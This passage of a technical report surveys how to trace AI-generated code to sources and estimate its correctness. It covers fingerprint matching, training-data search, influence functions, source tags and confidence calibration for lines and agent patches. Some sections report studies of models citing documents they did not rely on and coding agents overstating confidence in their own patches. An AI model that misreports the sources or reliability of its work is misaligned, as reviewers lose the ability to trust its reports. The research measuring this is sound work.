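In February 2026, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* announced that the feature had been extended to Copilot's coding agent, which works on tasks in the background. The agent's session logs highlight matching code and link to the original. The agent does not support Block mode, so an organisation that blocks matching suggestions will still receive matching code from the agent, with the highlight in the log as the only warning.

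A reviewer who reads only the diff will miss the agent's matches. Matches for inline suggestions are even harder to find, because the log is in the editor of the programmer who accepted the code, and a colleague reviewing the pull request would have to ask for it.

### Searching a model's own training data

GitHub's index covers public code, whether or not a model trained on it. BigCode, an open research project led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, could search the training data itself. In October 2022 it published The Stack, a collection of openly licensed code from GitHub. In May 2023 it released StarCoder, a code model trained on data from a later, 6.4-terabyte version of The Stack.

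*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes a fast membership test, which checks whether a piece of code was in the training data, and a full-text search, which finds its likely sources. BigCode's *StarCoder* Dataset Search returns the matching text with its repository, path, licence and programming language. According to an undated notice on its page, the server is down while the team migrates and re-indexes the data.

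A hit in such a search is better evidence than a match on GitHub, because it shows that the matching code was in the model's training data. It doesn't show that the matching file caused the suggestion. Hughes and colleagues call attribution a difficult technical problem for code models. They left out code whose licence requires attribution because they could not guarantee that people using the model would credit the right authors.

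### Matching code by its fingerprints

Many tools compare fingerprints, small sets of numbers computed from each file's text, because comparing a suggestion with every file in a large collection character by character would take far too long. The best-known method is Winnowing, the basis of the plagiarism detector MOSS. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo et al., 2026) describes its steps. A single line of the digit-shifting function is enough to illustrate them.

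The software first normalises the code by removing comments and spaces. The faulty line `if shift >= len(s):` becomes `ifshift>=len(s):`, which has 16 characters. Next, the software cuts the text into overlapping pieces of five characters: "ifshi", "fshif", "shift" and so on, 12 in all. A hash function turns each piece into a number, and the same piece always gives the same number. Finally, the software slides a window along the list, four hashes at a time, and keeps the smallest number in each window. Here are the results for the faulty line and the correct one, with invented two-digit hashes:

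| Line | Hashes in order | Fingerprints kept |
|---|---|---|
| `if shift >= len(s):` | 46, 71, 23, 58, 90, 37, 64, 82, 15, 49, 77, 31 | 23, 37, 15 |
| `if shift > len(s):` | 46, 71, 23, 58, 69, 12, 85, 40, 49, 77, 31 | 23, 12, 40, 31 |

In the faulty line, the first window contains 46, 71, 23 and 58, so the software keeps 23, which is also the smallest number in the next two windows. It also keeps 37 and 15 from the remaining windows.

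The software compares the lines by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of fingerprints they share divided by the number that appear in either. They share one of six, so their similarity is 0.17.

Four consecutive pieces span eight characters, so two files that share eight normalised characters in a row always share at least one fingerprint. The lines both contain "ifshift>", which is exactly eight characters long and produces the shared fingerprint 23. They also both contain "len(s):", which has only seven characters and produces no shared fingerprint here.

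Comparing a single line exaggerates the difference between the correct and faulty versions. The whole function has 103 characters after normalisation and 99 overlapping pieces, and only five of those pieces contain the "=" that makes the operator wrong. The two versions would therefore be scored as near duplicates. A high similarity score can lead a reviewer to a useful file, but the reviewer still has to read the code to find the difference.

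### Adding vector search

MOSS finds candidates through an index that lists the files containing each fingerprint. In tests by Gurioli and colleagues, search time grew almost in proportion to the number of files, which is a problem for training sets with billions of files. In May 2026 they proposed HybridSourceTracker, which narrows the search before it compares fingerprints.

The hybrid uses an encoder, a model with 300 million parameters that turns code into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Gurioli and colleagues trained it to give a 60-token fragment a vector close to that of its source file and far from those of other files. In half of the training fragments, they replaced some of the repeated names with random strings, so that the encoder would still recognise code after someone had renamed its variables. A database finds the 100 files whose vectors are closest to the suggestion's, and Winnowing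 then ranks them.

The main test used fragments cut from a collection of 100,000 snippets and measured how high each method ranked the true source. A fragment scores 1 if its source comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and 0 if the source is missing. The table gives average scores as percentages. It includes OLMoTrace, an earlier tool that looks for exact text matches, which was tested on fragments with renamed identifiers.

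| Fragment length in tokens | Vector search alone | Winnowing alone | Hybrid | OLMoTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.5 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| 15 | 21.9 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 31.4 |
| 30 | 53.8 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 39.2 |
| 60 | 81.2 | 84.2 | 89.6 | 44.3 |
| 120 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 95.4 | 53.4 |
| 480 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 67.3 |

The hybrid usually ranks the right file first for 60-token fragments, which average about six and a half lines. It is unreliable for fragments of one or two lines, which are rarely distinctive. OLMoTrace does best on the shortest fragments but falls behind on longer ones, because every renamed variable breaks an exact match.

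The hybrid's main advantage is speed. Vector search time grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, so making the collection ten times larger adds only a small, roughly constant amount of time. Gurioli and colleagues estimate that a search through billions of snippets would take less than a second, and ranking the 100 candidates takes about 0.3 milliseconds. The encoder has to process the entire collection once before the first search.

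The time estimate for billions of snippets is an extrapolation, and the accuracy figures are probably too optimistic for real suggestions. The accuracy tests stopped at 100,000 snippets, and a larger collection would contain many more near-duplicates. The test fragments also came from the collection itself rather than from a code model, so each had a true source to find, with at most some names changed. A real suggestion may combine many sources or have none, but the hybrid would still return a ranked list.

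Gurioli and colleagues asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how similar the fragments were to files that the hybrid had retrieved by mistake. For 60-token fragments, the average was 2.2, compared with 4.5 for the true sources. A reviewer who opens a wrongly retrieved file will therefore often notice that it doesn't match.

Tracing code to a model's training data in this way requires access to that data. The collection in these tests came from The Stack v2, the open dataset behind the model StarCoder2. Its records include each file's repository, commit dates and detected licences, so a match can lead to an author and a licence. For most commercial models, outsiders have no such collection to search. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary is not enough to search for a particular function. A team could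 run the hybrid on public code instead, but a match would then show only resemblance. Gurioli and colleagues do not claim that a match proves the model memorised the file, even when the search uses the right training data.

### Links that assistants supply

Some chat assistants add web links to the code they write. Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, tested two of them, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Google's Gemini. They gave each assistant 278 programming tasks in six languages and set aside the tasks where the code was so simple that anyone might have written it the same way. Annotators then examined the 1,520 links for the remaining tasks. These are the totals across the six languages:

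| | Bing Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Links supplied | 1,006 | 514 |
| Links relevant to the task and in the right language | 565 (56%) | 168 (33%) |
| Tasks with at least one link to similar code | 115 of 175 (66%) | 11 of 173 (6%) |

According to the paper's abstract, 66% of Bing Copilot's links and 28% of Gemini's were relevant, but these figures do not match the counts in the paper's tables. On either set of figures, many links were useless. Some were dead, and others led to code in the wrong language. Bing Copilot linked to Getty Images, a stock photo site, at least 49 times.

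Similar code was not always a likely source. For a task about case-insensitive text matching, a clone detector matched 100% of the generated code to code on a linked page, but the annotators rejected the link because names, values and comments differed. By contrast, Bing Copilot wrote Python code containing an address on GeeksforGeeks, a programming tutorial site, and one of Copilot's links led to identical code on that site, which is strong evidence of copying.

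Even an exact match between suggested code and code on a web page does not show which is the source. Bifolco and colleagues found that 28 of the pages Bing Copilot linked to had changed after the latest versions of the models came out, so an AI model may have written some of the code on them.

Asking the assistant to choose the best source did not help much. In a trial with 30 tasks for each assistant, Bing Copilot picked no relevant links and Gemini picked four. Both products have changed a lot since then, and their current links may be better.

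A more lasting problem is that both assistants add links after generating an answer, according to Bifolco and colleagues' classification. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that such links cannot be faithful, because a page found afterwards had no part in producing the answer. The page can still be a correct citation if it supports what the answer states.

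Wallat and colleagues also tested whether a model that receives documents before it answers might fit its citations to an answer it already has. They used Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents and cite them. After the model answered a question, they took a short cited phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. They reasoned that a bare phrase adds no useful information, so a model that had drawn on the original document should have no reason to cite the altered one.

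When the same phrase came up in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if the model had rated it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. This suggests that the model often matched words in its answer to words in the documents.

The 57% comes from documents altered to attract citations, so it does not measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful, though the abstract presents it as a share of citations that lack faithfulness. Citing a relevant document with the phrase added might also be reasonable. The experiment tested one model on general-knowledge questions and included no code.

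A coding agent may say it based a change on a particular file when it actually wrote the code from what it learned in training and found the file afterwards. A reviewer can open the file to check that the code is similar, but would have to rerun the agent with the file altered to find out whether the agent relied on it.

### Estimating the influence of training data

Influence functions address causation more directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had counted for more or less, without training the model again. The usual formula is:

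I_f(z) = −∇_θ f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θ L(z, θ)

- θ is the list of the model's weights after training.
- z is a training example, and L(z, θ) is the model's loss on it, which is high when the model gives the example's tokens low probabilities.
- f(θ) expresses the output of interest as a single number, such as the logarithm of the suggestion's probability.
- ∇_θ is the gradient, taken here with respect to the model's weights and not its input. The ᵀ turns the first gradient into a row, so that the whole product is one number.
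- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss on the example changes with the weights. Multiplying by −H⁻¹ converts this gradient into the change in the weights that further training would converge to, which is larger where the loss is flatter. Multiplying by the gradient of f then converts that change into a change in the output. A positive result means that giving the example more weight in training would make the suggestion more likely.

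In a hypothetical model with one parameter, if the gradient of f is 3, the gradient of the loss on the example is −2, and H is 4, the influence is −3 × 1/4 × (−2) = 1.5. Removing one of 1,000 training examples reduces its weight in the training loss by 1/1,000, so removing this example would lower the logarithm of the suggestion's probability by about 1.5/1,000, or 0.0015.

A model with 7 billion weights would have a Hessian with about 49 billion billion entries, far too many to compute, so researchers use approximations that ignore most of the interactions between weights. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers of large models rarely train for that long.

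Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied influence functions to models that write code. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 17,000 worked solutions to mathematical and programming problems, and used the average log probability of 100 correct answers as f. Hard mathematics problems had high influence on both mathematics and code, while easy programming problems influenced code more than hard programming problems did.

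They then tested the finding by changing the training data, and the scores changed in the expected direction, though the gain on code was small. Replacing easy mathematics problems with hard ones, and hard programming problems with easy ones, raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of 400 programming problems, from 33.8% to 35.3%. Making the opposite changes lowered it to 30.0%. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the score rose only from 45.3% to 45.5%.

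Developers can use these results to choose training data. A reviewer cannot use them to trace a single suggestion, because Kou, Tian and colleagues measured how fine-tuning examples affected a whole set of correct answers. They also did not score the much larger body of text and code from the model's original training, which is a more likely source of a familiar function.

### Testing whether influential examples are relevant

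A high influence score is hard to check because nobody knows the true causes of an ordinary output. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (November 2026) created cases where they knew much more about the causes. They removed all the sentences with a certain property from a body of English text, then trained one model with those sentences and another without them. They kept the test items that only the first model got right. If influence functions work as hoped, the removed sentences should rank among the most influential for those items.

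One property was the use of words like "himself". For a pair such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", the researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. They tested three approximations of the Hessian. In the largest models, which had trained on about 5 billion tokens, these were the best results:

| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten sentences with the property |
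|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are", as in "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as which city is a country's capital | 35% and 26% in two text collections |

BM25, a standard keyword search, found the right sentences for reflexives 100% of the time. It matched the best influence method on the word order of questions and did worse on the rest. So a search that uses no information about the model can sometimes find the relevant examples better than an influence function.

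A high-ranking sentence without the property may still be relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" might well help a model to learn "The boy hurt himself", and Sindlinger and colleagues found that, for grammar, most of the high-ranking sentences without the property were indirectly relevant. The results for facts were less encouraging. With one of the methods, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

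The tests used small models of an old type, GPT-2, and none involved code. If the results carry over, the files that most influenced a suggestion would often be related to it but not contain the pattern that a reviewer cares about.

Comparing two versions could still be useful for code. For the digit-shifting function, a researcher could look for training examples that favour ">=" over ">" at that point in the program. This requires the model's weights and training data, and the reviewer would already have to suspect the operator.

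### Source tags learned in training

A developer can train a model to output the source of its answers, instead of estimating influence afterwards. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each training dataset its own tag. They trained the model on every example in two forms, once as an ordinary question and answer and once with a debugging marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer puts the marker before a prompt, the trained model outputs an answer followed by a tag.

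The researchers tested the method, DebugLM, on two 8-billion-parameter models and five datasets, including medical questions and facts about fictional authors. On new questions from the same datasets, the tags identified the correct dataset about 96% of the time on average. A separate small classifier, trained to sort finished answers by dataset, was right about 98% of the time.

The classifier succeeded without access to the workings of the model that wrote the answers, so a system can pick the right dataset by recognising the kind of answer. DebugLM might be doing much the same, which makes the tags hard to interpret.

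Mo and colleagues argue that DebugLM does more than match an answer's text to a dataset. They tested it on multiple-choice questions that the model could answer only with a letter. Methods that relied on matching the answer's text became much less accurate, while DebugLM stayed accurate. But DebugLM still had the question as input, which may have been enough to identify the dataset. A stronger test would be to train a model without one dataset and check whether the answers DebugLM had attributed to that dataset change.

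A tag would also be too coarse for code review, because it names a dataset, which might contain millions of files. The experiments did not include a code dataset. Only a developer who controls the training can add the tags.

### Using a source in review

Licence checks are the best-supported use of these tools. A reviewer who has the matching file and its licence can judge how much of the code overlaps without knowing how the model came to write it. If the licence is unsuitable, the team can replace the code or ask for legal advice. Sometimes the match leads to a maintained library, which may be better to import than to copy. Finding no match does not rule out a licence problem, because every index has gaps and short or heavily edited passages are hard to find.

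A match also gives the reviewer code to compare with the suggestion, such as a version of the digit-shifting function with the right operator. The reviewer should also check the file's later history, because the links in GitHub's sample logs lead to one particular version of each file, and the project may since have repaired a fault that the suggestion still has. If the project has tests for the function, the team may be able to run them on the suggestion.

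None of this shows that the code is right in its new setting. Another project's rule might be to reverse the digits whenever the shift is at least the number of digits. In that project, ">=" would be correct and the tests would pass. The suggestion could match that project's file exactly and still break the rule in this task. Counting matches doesn't help either, because programmers copy common mistakes as readily as good code.

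None of these studies measured whether citations help people catch errors. Bifolco and colleagues had annotators judge the links, and Gurioli and colleagues measured how well their tool found known files. To test this, researchers could give reviewers the same faulty suggestions with and without citations and compare how often they catch the errors. Reviewers could well catch fewer errors with citations, if they see a link to a respected project and assume that someone has already checked the code.

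## Estimating how likely a suggestion is to be wrong, and in which lines

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1, attached to a token, a line or a whole suggestion, that estimates the probability that the code is right. This estimate is useful because a reviewer can know which words shaped a suggestion and where similar code exists without knowing whether the suggestion works. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy in which a team could accept high-scoring code after a light review, read medium-scoring code carefully, and reject low-scoring code or change the prompt. This policy makes sense only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the suggestions with a score of 0.9 are right.

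### Four sources of confidence

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway, but a tool has to combine them into a score for the line. An average can hide a low probability. If a line has five tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.45, 0.99 and 0.99, the average is 0.88, but the lowest is 0.45. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that most tokens in code changes by 14 open models had high probabilities and a few had far lower ones. The lowest probability in a change generally differed more between right and wrong changes than the average did.

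A model may give a variable name a low probability only because several names would work, and that name can score lower than an actual error. In the digit-shifting function, a model might give about 0.25 each to "s", "digits", "text" and "number" as the variable's name, and 0.5 each to ">" and ">=", only one of which is right. The name would get the lower score, although the choice of operator is more likely to cause a bug.

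Review comments often allow many acceptable edits. When models revised code to address such comments, Lin and colleagues found that averaged probabilities separated right revisions from wrong ones better than the lowest probability did. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether programs written by the open model Qwen3-Coder were correct. Classifiers that used only the model's most uncertain tokens did slightly worse than those that used only its confident tokens. Klassert suggests that many uncertain tokens are ambiguous but harmless choices.

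A reviewer can look at the alternatives to a token to tell whether the model was choosing between equally good options or was unsure which was correct. The tool in *TokenScope* displays the alternatives for each token and can continue the program from a different one. If the second most likely token is just another name for the same variable, the reviewer can usually move on, but if it is a different comparison operator, the line needs a test.

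The model can also rate its own code. A tool can prompt it for a number, or ask whether the code is correct and read the probability of the answer "True", which again requires token probabilities. The numbers models give tend to be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) tested commercial models on a range of general tasks and found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average, and that the models were more overconfident on hard tasks.

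A third approach is to send the same request several times and compare the answers. If three of five other solutions to the digit-shifting task also have ">=" at that point, the operator gets a confidence of 0.6. Every extra answer costs money, and the method fails if the model misinterprets the request in the same way each time, because every answer will then contain the same mistake. Harmless differences, such as different variable names, lower the confidence for correct lines.

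The fourth source, a probe on hidden states, differs from the others in needing many labelled examples before it can produce any score.

### Measuring calibration

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence p_i and the outcome o_i, which is 1 if item i is right and 0 if it is wrong:

B = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − o_i)²

Lower is better. The score is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on the base rate b, the share of items that are right. Someone who gives every item a confidence of b gets a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is very low if nearly all the code is right. The Brier skill score compares a tool with this constant guess:

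BSS = 1 − B / [b(1 − b)]

A perfect tool has a skill of 1. A skill of 0 means the tool does no better than the constant guess, and a negative skill means it does worse.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the items into buckets by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ_k (n_k/N) × |a_k − c_k|

Here n_k is the number of items in bucket k, a_k is the share of them that are right, and c_k is their average confidence.

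AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a tool with no information and 1 for a perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration.

Platt scaling corrects scores that are too high or too low. It uses items with known outcomes to choose two numbers, w and β, and then converts each score p into a new one:

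p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w × p + β)))

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose two tools rate the same 100 lines, 80 of which are right. Tool A gives every line a confidence of 0.80. Tool B gives 0.99 to 80 lines, of which 76 are right, and 0.90 to the other 20, of which 4 are right.

| | Scores | Brier score | Skill | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.80 for every line | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
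| Tool B | 0.99 or 0.90 | 0.169 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Tool B after Platt scaling | 0.95 or 0.20 | 0.070 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.88 |

Tool A has a perfect calibration error, because 80% of the lines with a confidence of 0.80 are right. It is useless to a reviewer, who still doesn't know which lines to read first. Tool B's original scores do slightly worse than the constant guess because they are far too high for the 20 doubtful lines. But those lines contain 16 of the 20 errors, so the ranking is good. Platt scaling, with w = 48.1 and β = −44.7, turns 0.99 into 0.95 and 0.90 into 0.20, which match the observed frequencies. (Researchers fit w and β on one set of items and test them on another, which makes the results less flattering.)

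Scaling can't add information. If right and wrong lines have similar scores, the best-fitting w is close to zero, which gives every line roughly the base rate. Spiess and colleagues call this bucket collapse, because all the scores end up in one bucket. It makes a useless tool look like Tool A, so a low calibration error means little without the skill score.

Even good forecasts can have skill scores well below 1. According to Spiess and colleagues, Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and the journalism site FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its World Cup predictions.

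### Scores for whole suggestions

Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, which were already ageing in 2024. The models wrote short functions, repaired one-line bugs and completed single lines in 1,988 functions from 50 open-source Python projects. Without scaling, almost no confidence score beat guessing the same probability every time, and the best skill score was about 0.05. Only 52% of line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed the projects' tests.

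The most successful method for line completion was to ask GPT-3.5 whether its completion was correct, with five of its earlier completions in the prompt, each marked as right or wrong. The researchers chose the five either at random or with BM25, a keyword search that found completions of similar code.

| Examples in the prompt | Skill before scaling | Skill after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 0.00 |
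| Five at random | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Five similar ones | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Random examples made the raw scores worse, so the improvement came from using similar examples. A team could collect its own examples by recording completions and their test results. The skill of 0.15 may be optimistic for a team just starting, because the examples in the experiment came from the same 50 projects as the code under test.

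Platt scaling also needs enough labelled examples of the right kind. Spiess and colleagues found that scaling could need more than 64 labelled suggestions to give a positive skill, and that accuracy kept improving into the hundreds. When they fitted the scaling on line completions and applied it to function writing, the average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. Scaling fitted on one collection of function-writing tasks worked nearly as well on another. A team that changes the kind of work it gives a model may therefore need to refit the scaling.

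### Scores for individual lines

With only a single score for a 50-line function, the reviewer still has to find the error. In December 2025, Gros and Devanbu compared all four sources of confidence on individual lines and tokens. They first had to determine which lines were wrong. This is difficult because a program that fails its tests can often be repaired in several ways.

The researchers used two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, to repair each failed solution with as few changes as possible. They gave the models the failing tests, fuller instructions and a reference solution if there was one. From the repairs that passed all the tests, they chose the one with the fewest changed or inserted lines. They counted a token as wrong if the repair changed it or inserted something just before it, and a line as wrong if it contained such a token. In the digit-shifting function, this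 marks ">=" and the third line. If the models found no repair, the researchers compared the failed solution with the reference, or dropped the problem if there was no reference.

These are the problems they used for GPT-4o:

| Dataset | Problems used | Solved by GPT-4o | Repaired by a stronger model | Compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 163 | 139 | 22 | 2 |
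| MBPP+ (short functions) | 353 | 273 | 54 | 26 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 654 | 361 | 293 | 0 |
| RepoCod (functions from GitHub projects) | 198 | 49 | 65 | 84 |

The labels are least reliable for RepoCod, the most realistic dataset. For 84 of its 149 failed solutions, they mark every difference from the original function. These differences make up about 64% of the tokens on average, and many of them may be harmless. For LiveCodeBench, the researchers dropped 401 failed solutions that neither model could repair, which probably removed some of the worst code.

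The researchers then scored each line in four ways. For token probability, they took the lowest value in the line. For multiple samples, they generated five more solutions with greater randomness, measured how many of them kept each token, and averaged the results over the line. For stated confidence, they asked GPT-4o to reason about the code and then write one number for each line. For the probe, they ran GPT-4o's finished code through the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and used that model's hidden states. They trained and tested the probe on different problems from the same four datasets.

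| Source of confidence | Skill before scaling | Skill after scaling | ECE after scaling | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Multiple samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Probe, 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Without scaling, only the probe beat the constant guess, as expected, since it had already been trained on the same kind of labels. After scaling, token probability had the lowest calibration error and the lowest skill, the same combination as Tool A. A highlight based on token probability would give the reviewer very little information. Stated confidence came close to the probe in skill without requiring access to a model's internal states.

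A probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder did slightly better, with a skill of 0.22 after scaling. The small model was thus nearly as useful for checking GPT-4o's code, although it could have written little of that code itself.

### Unfamiliar datasets

The probe's results were much worse when Gros and Devanbu trained it on three of the datasets and tested it on the fourth. Its skill on RepoCod was 0.06 before scaling and 0.08 after. The probe on the larger model reached only 0.05. The other sources of confidence needed no training, except to fit the scaling. These are the skill scores for lines of GPT-4o's code in each dataset, after scaling:

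| Dataset | Token probability | Multiple samples | Stated confidence | Probe trained on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| MBPP+ | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| RepoCod | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The probe did worse on RepoCod partly because RepoCod's functions belong to large projects, while the first three datasets contain self-contained exercises with similar prompts. The probe's training data included nothing like RepoCod's functions, and Gros and Devanbu conclude that a probe for such code needs at least some training data in the same style.

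The earlier test was also easier because it mixed datasets, and GPT-4o failed far more often on RepoCod than on HumanEval+. A probe could beat the constant guess by recognising project code and giving all of it low scores, without finding any errors. This wouldn't help reviewers, and it wouldn't beat the constant guess within a single dataset. The study doesn't isolate this effect, so it is unclear how much of the original 0.19 came from locating errors.

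Multiple samples did best on RepoCod, with a skill of 0.19. Gros and Devanbu suggest that models learn a lot from GitHub, and that sampling captures well what they have learned about such code. Some of the skill may also come from predicting style, because of how the lines were labelled. In more than half of the failed solutions, a line was marked wrong if it merely differed from the original function, and a line that GPT-4o writes differently each time probably does differ from it.

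Stated confidence showed the opposite pattern, working well on short exercises but hardly at all on RepoCod. Its strong result on HumanEval+ is based on only 24 wrong solutions.

All the figures in this table assume that someone has labelled code from the same dataset, because the researchers fitted the scaling on four-fifths of each dataset and tested it on the rest. A team with no labelled code would have only the unscaled scores. On RepoCod, the skill of those scores was −1.20 for token probability, −0.98 for stated confidence, −0.02 for multiple samples and 0.06 for the probe, so none of them would be much help in a review.

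### Changes to existing code

Most reviewers usually see changes to existing code rather than new functions in isolation. Lin and colleagues tested token probabilities on such changes, using open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families with up to 72 billion parameters. The models repaired bugs and security weaknesses that an automatic checker had found, or revised code in response to a reviewer's comment.

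CodeLlama-70B, the most accurate model at repairing bugs, reproduced the developer's repair exactly in 40.5% of 777 cases. After Platt scaling, the lowest token probability had a better Brier score (0.20) than the length-adjusted probability of the whole change (0.24), although its ECE was slightly higher (0.04 compared with 0.03). With this base rate, the Brier scores give a skill of about 0.17 for the lowest token probability and roughly zero for the whole change. The scaled scores for the whole change fell into only two of the ten buckets, while those for the lowest token probability covered eight.

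The advantage did not fully carry over to review comments, where the lowest token probability had an ECE of 0.21 for the same model. Its Brier score of 0.25 gives a skill of about zero. Lin and colleagues got better results by grouping similar changes and fitting Platt scaling separately for each group. This helped most with review comments, perhaps because they vary so much.

Probes have produced higher figures for whole programs. Klassert reports that a probe had a skill of 0.59 on Qwen3-Coder's answers to LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 0.38 for Platt scaling and 0.47 for the best of several more elaborate scaling methods based on output probabilities. Some of these answers contained no code, which may have made them easy to recognise as failures. In a separate test, a probe on the first and last tokens of the model's answers had a skill of 0.49 on LiveCodeBench but only 0.09 on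 BigCodeBench, where the tasks rely heavily on software libraries.

### Patches by coding agents

A coding agent's change can be long enough that it probably contains an error even if each line is very likely to be right. Solutions in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of demanding tasks from real repositories, average 107 lines across about four files. If each of 107 lines had a 99% chance of being right, and errors were independent, the complete patch would be right only 34% of the time.

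Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran three coding agents on 100 of these tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then read the patch and the repository and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. In another version, they told the second agent to look for bugs before estimating. The skill scores below are calculated from the paper's Brier scores and success rates.

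| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average confidence, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Skill, ordinary review | −0.76 | −2.79 | −0.83 |
| AUC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Average confidence, bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Skill, bug-finding review | −0.36 | −1.97 | −0.32 |
| AUC, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

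All the skill scores are negative, so a team would have done better assuming the average success rate for every patch than using the stated confidence. The ranking was also poor. The agents' estimates before any code existed had AUCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, so reading the finished patch did not clearly help. With 100 tasks, differences of this size could be due to chance.

Looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence, at roughly twice the cost for each patch. In one task, the agent had to make a search identifier available in Open Library, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. The objection was more useful here than the number, because a person could check it by reading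 that function.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding instructions lowered confidence by about the same amount for good and bad patches. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding review. But the scaled estimates may be little more than a constant guess of 35%, since their AUC was only 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.70).

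Other agents have ranked their patches much better. *EET* (2026), which describes a method of stopping agents early to save money, reports results on SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark of real repository tasks. Of the patches that GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored above 90 out of 100, between 63.6% and 92.6% passed the tests, depending on the agent and model. Of those scored below 40, between 8.7% and 13.8% passed. Scores like these could help a team decide which patches to inspect first, although a score above 90 was still too optimistic for the weaker combinations of agent and model. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference from Kaddour and colleagues' results, since models tend to be more overconfident on hard tasks.

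Newer models have since overtaken those used by the agents in both studies. If an agent always states 85% confidence, its calibration improves as its success rate rises towards 85%, but its score still doesn't distinguish failures from successes. A team that switches to a new model therefore has to check whether failed tasks get lower scores than successful ones, as well as whether the average score matches the success rate.

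A score also covers only the kinds of error recorded in its labels. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that most earlier work measured confidence on general tasks or on whether code functions correctly, and left out security. A function that puts unchecked user input into a database query may pass every ordinary test and correctly receive a high score for functioning as intended, yet still allow an attacker to read the whole database.

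## Reading signs of error from the model's internal states

A probe's score can fall sharply when the code differs from its training examples, as Gros and Devanbu found with project code. This happens because a probe learns anything that separates correct programs from incorrect ones in its training data. That could be a fault in the code, but it could also be the difficulty of the task or the style of the program.

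### Building a probe

The first step is to collect programs and label them right or wrong. Klassert took ten answers to each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems from each of four open models and ran the tests that come with the problems. A program counted as right only if it passed every test.

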